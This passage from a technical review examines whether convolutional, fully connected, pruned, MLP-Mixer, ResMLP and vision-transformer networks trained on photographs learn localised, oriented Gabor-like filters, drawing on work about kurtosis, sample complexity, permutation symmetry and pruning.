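Negative excess kurtosis is the hardest assumption to reconcile with photographs. Lufkin and colleagues do not report pixel kurtosis for photographs, and for raw brightness it depends on the collection and on how researchers normalise the images. But when Bell and Sejnowski whitened photographs with symmetric filters, whose outputs stay close to single pixels, the outputs had clearly positive excess kurtosis. If the kurtosis rule applied unchanged to such images, a classifier trained on them would learn waves.

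In convolutional networks trained on photographs, the excess kurtosis of the first-layer outputs changes in the opposite direction from the artificial example. Ricci and colleagues tracked these outputs in three deep networks during training on ImageNet. The mean excess kurtosis started near zero, rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. Gabor filters formed during the same period. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, the excess kurtosis became negative as the filters localised. Localised filters and non-Gaussian outputs appeared together in both cases, but Lufkin and colleagues' mechanism explains only the negative case. The ImageNet networks also had small filters by design, so part of their localisation came from the architecture.

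### How many examples it takes

Even where higher-order statistics favour a localised filter, gradient descent has to find it among many other directions in pixel space. Ricci and colleagues measured how hard this is on data that are Gaussian in every direction except one, $v$, along which a hidden variable takes the values $+1$ and $-1$. They whitened the data, so $v$ can't be identified from the covariances.

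Learning is hardest at the start. In $d$ dimensions, a random unit-length filter $w$ has an overlap $\alpha = w\cdot v$ of about $1/\sqrt d$ with the special direction $v$. For whitened data of this kind, the objective depends on $\alpha$ only through its fourth and higher powers, so the slope near the start is proportional to $\alpha^3$, or about $d^{-3/2}$. The slope remains close to zero along most of the early path, and random variation between examples obscures it. Ricci and colleagues call this stage the search phase.

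The number of examples needed to leave the search phase depends on the algorithm. The table applies the growth rates to the two sizes from the earlier example, a 9 by 9 neighbourhood and a 32 by 32 image. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only comparisons between entries are meaningful.

| Method | Growth | $d = 81$ | $d = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, with unlimited computation | $d$ | 81 | 1,024 |
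| Gradient descent on a specially smoothed objective | $d^2$ | 6,561 | 1.0 million |
| Ordinary gradient descent, one new example per step | $d^3$ | 531,441 | 1.1 billion |
| FastICA, one large batch per step | $d^4$ | 43 million | 1.1 trillion |

No efficient algorithm is expected to need fewer than on the order of $d^2$ examples, and reaching that limit requires an objective matched to the data, which is not available in practice. Under ordinary gradient descent, restricting a unit from the whole image to a 9 by 9 neighbourhood reduces the number of examples it needs by a factor of about 2,000. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) similarly concludes that large receptive fields can make learning impractical for a neuron that learns only from higher-order statistics, and suggests this as a reason why convolutional networks benefit from local connections.

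FastICA needs fewer examples on photographs than in the worst case. When Ricci and colleagues ran it on ImageNet patches, it remained in the search phase with $2d$ examples but made progress from the first steps with $2d^2$, although the theory for their artificial data predicts that it should need about $d^4$. They think this is because photographs are very strongly non-Gaussian along Gabor filters, and because random fluctuations, which are large at these sizes, help somewhat. The third-order cumulant of photographs can't explain the result, because FastICA's standard objectives are symmetric and don't depend on it. Heavy tails alone don't change the growth rate either.

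The uneven spectrum of photographs may also help. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a fully connected network on 16 by 16 pixel patches to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. Early in training it did equally well on both, so it was using only the strengths of the waves. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, which means it had begun to use the phases as well.

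They then made all waves equally strong in every image, leaving only the phases to tell the classes apart, and learning started much later. In another version, both classes shared the natural decline in wave strength from coarse to fine detail, so again only the phases differed. The network learned considerably faster than with equal strengths. A deep convolutional network on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

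For artificial data with a flat spectrum, they proved that gradient descent needs on the order of $N^3$ examples to detect a signal hidden in the phases of $N$-pixel inputs. When the spectrum declines as it does in photographs, they argue that slightly more than $N$ examples suffice if the signal lies in one of the stronger waves, but this is a conjecture because one step of the calculation is missing. The artificial signal is a change in the phase of a single wave, and the filter that detects it is a wave across the whole input. The faster learning therefore applies to detecting phase information, and they did not test whether it extends to localised filters in fully connected networks.

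## Fully connected networks trained on photographs

Photographs violate some of the assumptions under which fully connected networks learn localised filters from artificial images. Olah and colleagues' claim that these networks learn Gabor filters on real visual tasks must therefore be tested separately. Fully connected networks also make it clear what photographs contribute, because their wiring doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours.

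### Shuffling the pixels

If the pixels of every image are rearranged in the same way, so that pixel 1 always moves to position 507, for example, a convolutional network does much worse, because each neighbourhood now holds pixels from all over the original photograph. A fully connected network learns as well as before, provided its initial weights are drawn independently from the same distribution.

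To see why, let the matrix $P$ carry out the shuffle and let $W$ hold the first-layer weights, one filter per row. Shuffling the weights along with the pixels leaves every hidden unit's summed input unchanged:

$$(WP^\top)(Px) = Wx .$$

The rest of the network then computes the same outputs and makes the same errors. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta\sum\delta\,x^\top$ from the first-layer weights. The sum runs over the training images, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\delta$ lists how strongly the error depends on each unit's summed input. For the shuffled network, one step gives

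$$WP^\top - \eta\sum\delta\,(Px)^\top = \Big(W - \eta\sum\delta\,x^\top\Big)P^\top ,$$

so its weights are still a shuffled copy of the original network's, and they stay that way at every later step. The random start doesn't spoil the match, because shuffling independent draws from one distribution leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved a general version of this argument for networks of any depth.

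If a fully connected network learns local filters, their locality must come from the data, which here includes augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Cropping or flipping a photograph depends on where its pixels are, so augmentation can give the network information about pixel layout that its wiring does not.

### Rotating the input space

The same algebra holds for any matrix $U$ with $U^\top U = I$ in place of $P$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the space whose coordinates are the pixel values, which is different from rotating the picture. One such matrix converts the pixel values into the strengths of waves across the image. The argument then requires the distribution of the starting weights to stay the same under every such $U$. Independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and equal variance meet this condition because their joint probability density depends only on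 the sum of their squares.

Li and colleagues list which common training choices preserve each symmetry.

| Choice | Unaffected by shuffling pixels | Unaffected by rotating the input space |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Yes | Yes |
| Adam or AdaGrad | Yes | No |
| Independent Gaussian starting weights | Yes | Yes |
| Other independent, identically distributed starting weights | Yes | Not in general |
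| Penalty on squared weights ($\ell_2$) | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty on absolute weights ($\ell_1$) | Yes | No |

Adam and AdaGrad are variants of gradient descent that divide each weight's step by a measure of the size of its past gradients, which makes their paths depend on the choice of axes. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4), plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 4), while Adam's is proportional to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0), which corresponds to the direction (3, 4) in the original coordinates.

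The $\ell_1$ penalty also depends on the axes. The filters (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same sum of squares, but their absolute weights add up to 1 and 2, so the penalty favours the single pixel. Deleting a network's smallest weights has a similar bias.

With Gaussian starting weights and plain gradient descent, training does not inherently favor a filter confined to a few pixels over a wave that covers the image. An $\ell_1$ penalty favors filters with few non-zero weights, but it does not depend on where those weights are. If the pixels of every photograph were shuffled in the same way, training with the penalty would produce the same weights, scattered over the image. A sparsity penalty can therefore explain why a filter has few non-zero weights, but not why they are next to one another.

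### Dense filters from plain gradient descent

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) compares three versions of one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The convolutional version has one layer of 9 by 9 pixel filters followed by two fully connected layers. The other two versions differ only in the first layer, which is locally connected in one and fully connected in the other. Each first-layer unit has 243 weights in the locally connected version (81 pixels in three colours) and 3,072 in the fully connected version. The fully connected version has about 256 million weights in total.

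Under gradient descent, the fully connected version learned dense rather than localised filters, with large weights all over the image. The filters were not noise, since neighbouring weights had similar values. The update rule suggests a reason for this similarity. Each step adds a weighted sum of training images to a filter, so without a penalty, a trained filter is its starting weights plus a weighted sum of photographs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, and such sums tend to inherit this similarity. Pairwise pixel statistics are therefore enough to produce this kind of smoothness.

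This is direct evidence against the claim about Gabor filters, but it comes from only one small collection of photographs. The network had far more weights than training images, and a larger collection might have given a different result.

### Sparse filters from β-LASSO

Neyshabur then trained the same fully connected network with β-LASSO, a variant of the LASSO, the standard statistical method based on the $\ell_1$ penalty. Each step has two parts. The first is ordinary gradient descent on the network's error $f$ plus the penalty:

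$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\big[\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for a weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second part sets the weight to zero if $|\theta'| < \beta\lambda$ and otherwise leaves it at $\theta'$.

The penalty pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. A weight survives only if the error gradient keeps pushing it the other way. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 50 and the initial step size 0.1, so the penalty alone would need 500 steps to shrink a weight from the cut-off to zero, but a weight that falls below the cut-off is set to zero at once. A deleted weight can return only if a single gradient step takes it past the cut-off, which at first requires a gradient of at least $500\lambda$. As the step size falls during training, the required gradient grows and the pattern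 of connections settles.

| First layer | Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Gradient descent | 87.05% |
| Locally connected | Gradient descent | 85.86% |
| Fully connected | Gradient descent | 78.63% |
| Fully connected | $\ell_1$ penalty without a cut-off ($\beta=0$) | 82.45% |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO ($\beta=50$) | 85.19% |

β-LASSO closed about nine tenths of the gap between the fully connected and locally connected networks. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the fully connected network with β-LASSO reached 94.07%, slightly above both the locally connected network (93.98%) and the convolutional one (93.38%).

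The filters also became sparse and local. The first layer kept fewer weights than that of the locally connected network, averaging fewer than 243 per unit. Many filters used spaced-out pixels within a neighbourhood instead of every pixel in it. Neyshabur suggests that adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information, so the same number of weights can cover a larger area if they are spaced out.

By the shuffling argument, the penalty cannot have caused the surviving weights to cluster. The clustering came from the photographs, or from the augmentation that Neyshabur used in all these runs. The published comparison concerns how sparse and local the filters are, so it doesn't establish whether they are oriented or whether different units learned matching filters.

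### Pruning in rounds

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, obtained local connections without a penalty or augmentation. They used iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly trains a network and deletes its smallest weights. Their images came from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with almost 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Every round went as follows:

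1. Train the network for 100,000 steps, with 1,000 images per step.
2. In each hidden layer, delete the 30% of the remaining weights that have the smallest absolute values.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had after the first 1,000 steps of the first round.
4. Start the next round with only these weights.

After $n$ rounds, a fraction $0.7^n of the weights remains. Thirteen rounds leave about 1%, or an average of 30 of each first-layer unit's 3,072 weights. Accuracy was below 9% for the full network and above 12% after these thirteen rounds. Both figures are low because the task is hard for a simple network with tiny, unaugmented images, but guessing would give 0.1%.

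The surviving connections form a mask, a map of which pixels a unit still receives. To measure locality, Pellegrini and Biroli counted how often two pixels separated by a given displacement fed the same unit. Short displacements were much more common than in randomly pruned networks, both within a colour channel and between channels. Some units kept far more connections than average, and others kept almost none. Deleting the best-connected units reduced accuracy much faster than deleting the same number of weights from other units.

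The paper appeared in revised form as *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge* (2022). In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a smaller network and compared it with one-shot pruning. One-shot pruning trains the network once and deletes all the unwanted weights at once. Its masks were noisier and less local, but still clearly more local than random ones. Since one-shot pruning involves no retraining, the largest weights must already have been clustered after ordinary training, and the later rounds of iterative pruning sharpen that pattern.

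### A local mask is not yet an oriented filter

A mask records which weights survive but not their values. The surviving weights in a compact block could all be positive, making the filter a blob, or they could be positive on the left and negative on the right, making it an edge detector. Even a long, thin mask doesn't show that a unit detects edges, because the unit might add up the pixels along a line.

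Pellegrini and Biroli therefore also showed the weights of some of the best-connected units. The filters included vertical, horizontal and oblique stripes, with positive and negative weights alternating across the long direction, as in a Gabor function. Very similar filters appeared at different places in the image. This is the closest result to Gabor filters in this literature for supervised fully connected networks trained on photographs.

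The evidence is still mostly visual. Pellegrini and Biroli picked these units by hand from the best-connected 5%, and did not fit Gabor functions or count how many units were oriented. Units near the middle of the ranking, with about 20 connections each, had no well-defined structure. Some of the best-connected masks had two parts placed symmetrically on the left and right, or lay along the border of the image, rather than forming simple local patches.

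The masks favoured horizontal and vertical directions. To check whether the pixel grid caused this, Pellegrini and Biroli rotated all the photographs by 20 degrees and trained again. The preferred directions rotated with the photographs, so they came from what the photographs showed. A fully connected network can therefore learn orientation from images, but it also learns their uneven mixture of angles, which is a poor basis for a complete set of rotated copies of a mask.

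The content of the photographs also depended on position, since photographers tend to put their subjects in the middle. The surviving connections were concentrated near the centre and the borders. In another experiment, Pellegrini and Biroli removed this dependence by shifting each photograph a random distance every time they showed it to the network, wrapping the edges around. Nearby pixels still tended to feed the same unit, and many filters were patterns of stripes or patches with various angles and spacings. Pellegrini and Biroli suggest that Gabor-like filters come from combining such patterns with the original images' focus on certain places. If so, photographic composition partly explains why the filters are small. However, wrapping adds artificial straight seams, so the shifted images are an imperfect substitute for a naturally translation-invariant collection.

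### What the photographs and labels have to supply

Local masks need many training images. When Pellegrini and Biroli trained on 30% of ImageNet32, only the better-connected units had local masks. On the smallest subsets, down to 2% of the images, the connections looked as if weights had been deleted at random, and pruning no longer improved accuracy. In their interpretation, accidental differences between weights are as large as the useful ones when there are few images, so a weight's size no longer shows whether it matters.

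The network also needs suitable labels to develop local masks. Pellegrini and Biroli merged the 1,000 categories into ten larger ones in two ways. One grouped similar things, such as dogs or devices. The other grouped categories by the last digit of their number in the dataset, so each group was an arbitrary mixture. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful groups and at most 13% on the arbitrary ones, where it mainly memorised the training images. Local masks appeared only with the meaningful groups. When half the groups were meaningful, or when each group was partly so, the results fell in between.

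This may be consistent with the finding of Maennel and colleagues and of Chowers and Weiss that random labels hardly change the first layer, because their measurements could not distinguish local filters from shapeless ones. Labels may therefore still determine whether filters become local.

Smoothness alone might produce clustered masks, because the neighbours of a large weight are usually large too when weights vary smoothly. The masks would then reflect only the covariances of photographs. Redman and colleagues tested this by building a Gaussian clone of ImageNet32 and pruning a network trained on it. After ten rounds, the masks had no obvious structure and were much wider than those from the original photographs. They conclude that iterative pruning produces local filters only when the data have non-Gaussian statistics.

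The clone supports that conclusion but does not prove it. Redman and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian for each category and colour channel, which leaves out correlations between colours. They used about 100 photographs per category, and a covariance matrix estimated from 100 images has variance in at most 99 directions, though each channel has 1,024 pixels. Each category in the clone therefore varies in far fewer ways than real photographs do. They also did not use the clone to assess classification accuracy. Pellegrini and Biroli found that masks lose their locality on real photographs when a network can only memorise, and memorisation could also contribute to the result on the clone.

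Redman and colleagues also ran ICA on all 50,000 ImageNet32 test photographs. Many of the 64 components were localised, while the principal components were waves across the image. Earlier ICA experiments had used patches from random positions, but this result shows that ICA can also find local filters in whole photographs with a fixed frame. However, the pruned masks generally did not match the ICA components, so pruning is not just another way to compute them.

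### Kurtosis during pruning

Redman and colleagues proposed that pruning creates a feedback loop in which deleting weights makes the units' summed inputs less Gaussian, and the next round of training then produces more local filters, which make the summed inputs less Gaussian still. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian. In the first hidden layer, it was above 3 and rose almost steadily with each round of iterative pruning. One-shot pruning raised it less, and random pruning hardly raised it at all. Kurtosis became higher under iterative pruning than under one-shot pruning before the filters became narrower.

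To examine single weights, they computed a "cavity score". For a unit whose kurtosis is above 3, the score of weight $j$ is

$$\frac{\text{kurtosis without weight } j - \text{kurtosis with all weights}}{\text{kurtosis with all weights}} .$$

A positive score means that deleting the weight would make the unit's summed input less Gaussian. Before any pruning, the weights later deleted in the first two rounds had positive scores on average, and those that lasted until the fourth round or later had negative ones. The remaining weights' scores changed as pruning went on. The average score of weights deleted in the eighth round was negative until the seventh round ended, and then became positive.

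The timing fits the proposed loop, but it doesn't show that rising kurtosis causes localisation. Weights that mostly add unrelated variation make a sum more Gaussian, and they are also likely to be small after training. Deleting them would raise the kurtosis even if kurtosis had no influence on the filters. Redman and colleagues propose the stronger hypothesis that pruning raises kurtosis as much as possible. They acknowledge that fully proving this would require an infeasible comparison of every possible choice of weights to delete.

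The sign of the excess kurtosis also differs from that in Lufkin and colleagues' theory. In the theory, a neuron localises if its inputs have sufficiently negative excess kurtosis, but here the filters localise while the excess kurtosis of the summed inputs is positive. Redman and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how stochastic gradient descent interacts with large image collections. Pruning may also matter in its own right, since it favours a few large weights and the theory doesn't include such an effect.

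### Larger perceptrons and augmented images

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained much larger fully connected networks (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) without deleting any weights. The largest network had 124 million weights. They used ImageNet-21k, which has about 12 million photographs in 11,000 categories, and reduced the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. They augmented the images with random crops, left-right flips and MixUp, which blends two images and their labels.

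After further training on CIFAR-10, the largest network classified 94.2% of test images correctly. A smaller network reached 91.5% with augmentation in the first stage of training but only 69.9% without it. The latter is lower than the 75.4% reached by a similar network trained on augmented CIFAR-10 images from the start, without ImageNet-21k.

The first-layer filters followed the same pattern. With augmentation, they became more structured and localised as the number of training photographs grew, but without it they remained largely structureless and showed no locality, even after training on all 12 million photographs.

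Random crops are a likely explanation, because they supply some of the translation symmetry that Olshausen and Field got by sampling patches. Bachmann and colleagues describe augmentation as an indirect source of inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions over others. They only compared using all three kinds of augmentation with using none, so the contribution of crops alone is unknown.

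These filters are also hard to interpret because the first layer in Bachmann and colleagues' networks is purely linear, and the next layer mixes its outputs freely before applying a nonlinear function. The network can therefore compute the same function with quite different first-layer filters if the later weights change to compensate. Even when the first-layer filters look structureless, there could be local filters that appear only when the first two layers are multiplied together. This weakens the evidence that unaugmented networks have no local filters, but it makes the locality of the augmented networks' filters more striking, since the architecture does not require it.

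Bachmann and colleagues do not report whether the local filters are oriented, and their pictures are not enough to tell. The pictures show 25 filters per network and, at each pixel, only the largest of the three colour weights.

### Which properties have appeared

The table compares these results with the five properties of an oriented feature family. "Not shown" means the published measurements don't determine whether the property is present.

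| Training on photographs | Localised | Oriented | Selective for spatial frequency | Copies across positions | Copies across orientations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent without augmentation | Weakly, in the position of the largest weights | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Gradient descent with augmentation | Not on CIFAR-10, but increasingly on larger collections | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
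| β-LASSO with augmentation | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Iterative pruning | Yes, for well-connected units | Yes, in selected units | Suggested by stripes in selected units | Similar filters in some places | Several angles, but no matched sets |
| ICA on random patches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approximately | Several angles, but not exact copies |

When supervised fully connected networks are trained on photographs without sparsity or pruning, there is good evidence only that their filters become localised, and this is clearest with heavy data augmentation. Oriented filters have appeared after pruning, and complete sets of Gabor filters have appeared only in unsupervised learning from image patches. There is therefore no direct evidence that ordinary training gives a fully connected network Gabor filters at many positions, orientations and scales. Ingrosso and Goldt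 make the opposite claim, that no convolutional structure develops without special regularisation, which is too strong unless augmentation counts as regularisation.

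## Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers: shared across patches, free within them

Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers were introduced as alternatives to convolution, and with enough training data they classify photographs about as well as good convolutional networks. Both still use the same weights across patches, so their filters can't directly show whether a network needs weight sharing to learn oriented feature families. They can only show what a network learns within a patch, where the weights are not shared.

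### Where each architecture shares weights

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network first cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The first layer, the patch embedding, multiplies each patch by a matrix $E$:

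$$z_p = x_p E, \qquad p = 1, \dots, 196.$$

Here $x_p$ lists the pixel values in patch $p$, and $z_p$ is a list of $D$ numbers that represents the patch in the rest of the network. Each column of $E$ is a filter the size of a patch. Since $E$ is the same for all patches, each filter acts at 196 positions. The layer is therefore a convolution whose stride, the step between filter positions, is 16 pixels, the width of the filter. Ordinary convolutional layers usually have a stride of one or two pixels.

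The basic version of the vision transformer has $D = 768$, which gives the following counts for the first layer.

| First layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 768 × 768 | 589,824 |
| A separate matrix for each patch | 589,824 × 196 | 115,605,504 |
| Fully connected, same number of outputs | 150,528 × 150,528 | about 22.7 billion |

If the photograph moves by exactly 16 pixels, the embeddings move by one patch. If it moves by one pixel, the contents of every patch change, and the architecture does not relate the new embeddings to the old ones. A filter that detects a vertical edge in the third column of a patch does not detect the same edge in the fourth column, so the network needs another filter. Weight sharing copies each filter to every patch, but the network has to learn any shifted copies within a patch.

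Olshausen and Field's sparse coding and Bell and Sejnowski's ICA also learned separate filters within a small window from many patches. The main difference is that a vision transformer learns from labels and has no built-in preference for sparse or independent outputs.

After the patch embedding, the vision transformer adds a learned list of numbers to each patch, called a position embedding, which differs from patch to patch. It then alternates between two kinds of layer. One is a small fully connected network that processes each patch separately, with the same weights for all patches. The other is self-attention, which passes information between patches. It multiplies each patch's representation by three matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Patch $i$ then receives a weighted sum of all the values, in which patch $j$ has the weight

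$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The three matrices are the same for all patches. The connection between two patches therefore depends on what they contain and on their position embeddings, and it changes from image to image.

Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) replaced self-attention with fixed weights in *MLP-Mixer*. Their network arranges the embeddings in a table $X$ with one row per patch and one column per channel, where a channel is the output of one embedding filter. Each layer has two steps:

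$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(X)_{*,i}\big), \qquad Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LN}(U)_{j,*}\big).$$

LN is a normalisation step, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that passes large positive inputs and suppresses negative ones. The left-hand step, token mixing, takes column $i$ of the table, a map of one channel over the whole image. Each hidden unit in this step has a separate weight for each of the 196 patches, so it is fully connected across positions. The right-hand step, channel mixing, takes row $j$, a single patch, and uses the same weights for every patch.

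| Layer | Network | Same weights for all patches | What can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | Both | Yes | The weights of pixels within a patch |
| Position embedding | Transformer | No | A list of numbers for each patch |
| Self-attention | Transformer | Yes | Connections, according to content and position embeddings |
| Token mixing | Mixer | No | A weight for each patch |
| Channel mixing and its transformer equivalent | Both | Yes | The weights between channels |

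Token mixing shares weights in an unusual way, applying the same $W_1$ and $W_2$ to every channel. With 768 channels and 384 hidden units, $W_1$ has 75,264 weights, and separate weights for each channel would raise this to about 58 million. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried separate weights and saw no noticeable improvement. Sharing across channels gives each unit 768 maps to learn from per image, where an ordinary fully connected unit gets one image, but it doesn't force a unit to be local or to match another unit at a different position.

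### Filters within a patch

Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined the patch embedding of a large vision transformer with 32 by 32 pixel patches. They published the leading principal components of its filters, the patterns along which the filters differ most, and described them as plausible basis functions for the fine structure within a patch. They did not measure orientation or size.

The components also can't show whether individual filters are localised, because they look the same for edge detectors and for shapeless mixtures of them. Chowers and Weiss's energy profiles have the same limitation.

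Examining a vision transformer's individual filters would not help much either, because later layers could undo almost any mixing of them, except for a few mixtures that the normalisation step rules out. The same is true of Bachmann and colleagues' fully connected networks. The Mixer does not have this ambiguity, because token mixing applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each channel separately. Mixing its channels would change what the network computes, so it makes sense to examine each filter individually.

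Tolstikhin and colleagues found that the Mixer's embedding filters depend strongly on patch size. With 32 by 32 pixel patches, Mixers of every size learned Gabor-like filters with low spatial frequencies. With 16 by 16 pixel patches they did not, and most of the filters in the published example had high frequencies and no clear structure. Both published examples come from networks trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images, so a very large training set is evidently not enough to produce Gabor filters in a patch embedding.

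Compression may explain the difference, although Tolstikhin and colleagues did not test this. A 32 by 32 colour patch contains 3,072 numbers, but the middle-sized Mixer has only 768 channels, so its embedding must discard three quarters of the dimensions. A 16 by 16 patch contains 768 numbers, so the same network can keep them all. Most of the variance in photographs is in coarse waves, so a layer that has to compress loses least by keeping those. The smallest Mixer has 512 channels and must also compress 16 by 16 patches, but only by a third, which would have to be too little to matter if this explanation is right.

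On this account, pairwise statistics would be enough to form oriented filters. The linear compression with the lowest squared error keeps the leading principal components, and in a small window the low-order components already look like edge and bar filters. Gabor-like, low-frequency filters as wide as the patch would fit this account. Chowers and Weiss predicted first-layer energy profiles from covariances alone, which makes it more plausible. Filters much smaller than the patch would count against it, as would a network that failed to learn the same filters from a Gaussian clone of its training images. Neither Dosovitskiy and colleagues nor Tolstikhin and colleagues report either test, so their patch embeddings are not evidence that classifiers use higher-order statistics to form oriented filters.

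The 32-pixel Mixer is still informative because it learned Gabor-like filters with relatively little weight sharing. It applies each filter at only 49 positions per image, 32 pixels apart, while an early convolutional layer with a stride of one would apply each filter at about a thousand times as many. But the result does not show that Gabor-like filters appear without any sharing.

### Weights between patches

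Token mixing is a cleaner test because its weights can differ at every position. In a Mixer trained on JFT-300M with 16 by 16 pixel patches, each hidden unit of the first token-mixing layer has 196 weights, which form a 14 by 14 picture. Tolstikhin and colleagues report that some units cover the whole image and others a smaller region. Many come in pairs with the same pattern and opposite signs, as in convolutional networks. In later layers, the units have no clearly identifiable structure.

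Each weight in these pictures applies to an entire patch, so a unit with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right compares how strongly a channel responds in the two halves of the photograph. It does not detect edges, even if its picture has stripes. Mixers trained on ImageNet and ImageNet-21k developed units with a different structure, which Tolstikhin and colleagues attribute to the heavy data augmentation in those runs. But the training images also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

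Two related networks came much closer to convolution. One of them, ResMLP (Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron, 2021), reduces the Mixer's two-layer token mixing to a single linear layer, as the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021) notes. For 196 patches, this layer is a matrix $A$ with 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights. Row $i$ sets how much each patch contributes to the update of patch $i$, and all channels share the same matrix.

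For a 24-layer network trained on ImageNet, Touvron and colleagues displayed the rows of $A$ as pictures. In the early layers, the rows had large weights only near their own patch and looked like shifted versions of one another. In many layers, the large weights also extended along the patch's row and column, forming a cross. In the last seven layers, each row instead had a spike at its own patch and weak, diffuse weights elsewhere.

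They then replaced this layer in a 12-layer network with several alternatives.

| Connection between patches | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| Free weights, as in ResMLP | 76.6% |
| 3 by 3 convolution, one filter per channel | 76.3% |
| Full 3 by 3 convolution, with about twice the parameters | 77.3% |

Built-in locality and weight sharing made almost no difference to accuracy when the convolution kept the channels separate, as ResMLP's own layer does. This fits the pictures, since a layer that learns something close to a convolution has little to gain from being restricted to one.

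Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021) found the same tendency in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, which introduces a network called gMLP. It splits the channels into two halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, mixes one half across patches with a matrix $W$, and multiplies the other half by the result:

$$s(Z) = Z_1 \odot (W Z_2 + b),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. After training on ImageNet, each $W$ acted much like a convolution with an irregularly shaped kernel. Liu and colleagues also trained gMLP to fill in missing words in text. Its matrices always became nearly Toeplitz, meaning that the weight between positions $i$ and $j$ depends only on $i-j$, as in a convolution. When they imposed that form as a rule, the quality of the model did not change.

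### Why the rows become copies

A symmetry argument accounts for the copies in gMLP. Let $P$ be the matrix that shifts all patches one place along the grid, with patches that leave on one side returning on the other. Suppose that shifted photographs are as common as the originals and have the same labels, and that the rest of the network treats all patches alike. Shifting the patches and the weights between them together then leaves the average error $L$ unchanged, so

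$$L(PWP^\top) = L(W), \qquad \nabla L(PWP^\top) = P\,\nabla L(W)\,P^\top .$$

If $W$ starts at zero, it equals $PWP^\top$. By the equation on the right, its gradient has the same symmetry, and so does $W$ after every step of gradient descent on the average error. Since this holds for shifts in both directions, each weight depends only on the offset between two patches, and $W$ is a convolution. Liu and colleagues started $W$ close to zero, but real photographs don't wrap around, photographers centre their subjects, and training uses small random batches, so the copies are only approximate.

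The argument explains why the rows match but not why they are local. Their locality must come from the photographs, and pairwise statistics may be enough to produce it too. Each row of $W$ or $A$ belongs to one patch, just as each output in symmetric whitening and linear denoising belongs to one pixel. In those two cases, covariances alone produce local filters that repeat across positions. The hidden units in the Mixer's token mixing do not belong to particular patches, and they start from different random weights. This could be why some of them spread over the whole image, although the networks also differ in other ways.

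ResMLP and gMLP provide the clearest evidence so far that ordinary training on photographs can produce matching local weights at different positions without a rule that requires them. But the argument depends on the embedding matrix that all patches still share. If each patch had its own matrix, with its own random start, a channel could represent vertical edges in one patch and green areas in the next, and there would be no reason for the weights between patches to match. The matching weights also connect whole patches rather than pixels, and neither paper reports oriented families among them.

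Vision transformers learn some of the image's layout through their position embeddings, which start without information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. In the lowest layers, some attention heads (parallel copies of the self-attention step) drew on most of the image, while others consistently drew on nearby patches. These local heads were less common when a convolutional network processed the image first, so they may partly serve the same function as early convolutional layers.

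### Shuffled pixels

A fully connected network learns equally well if the pixels of every photograph are shuffled in the same way. Tolstikhin and colleagues used such shuffling to compare a Mixer with a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. They trained both on JFT-300M and tested how well a linear classifier could use their outputs to recognise ImageNet categories from five examples each.

One shuffle changed the order of the patches and rearranged the pixels within every patch in the same way. The Mixer's accuracy stayed the same, while the ResNet did much worse. The Mixer's result is expected, because rearranging the rows of $E$ compensates for the shuffled pixels and rearranging the token-mixing weights compensates for the shuffled patches.

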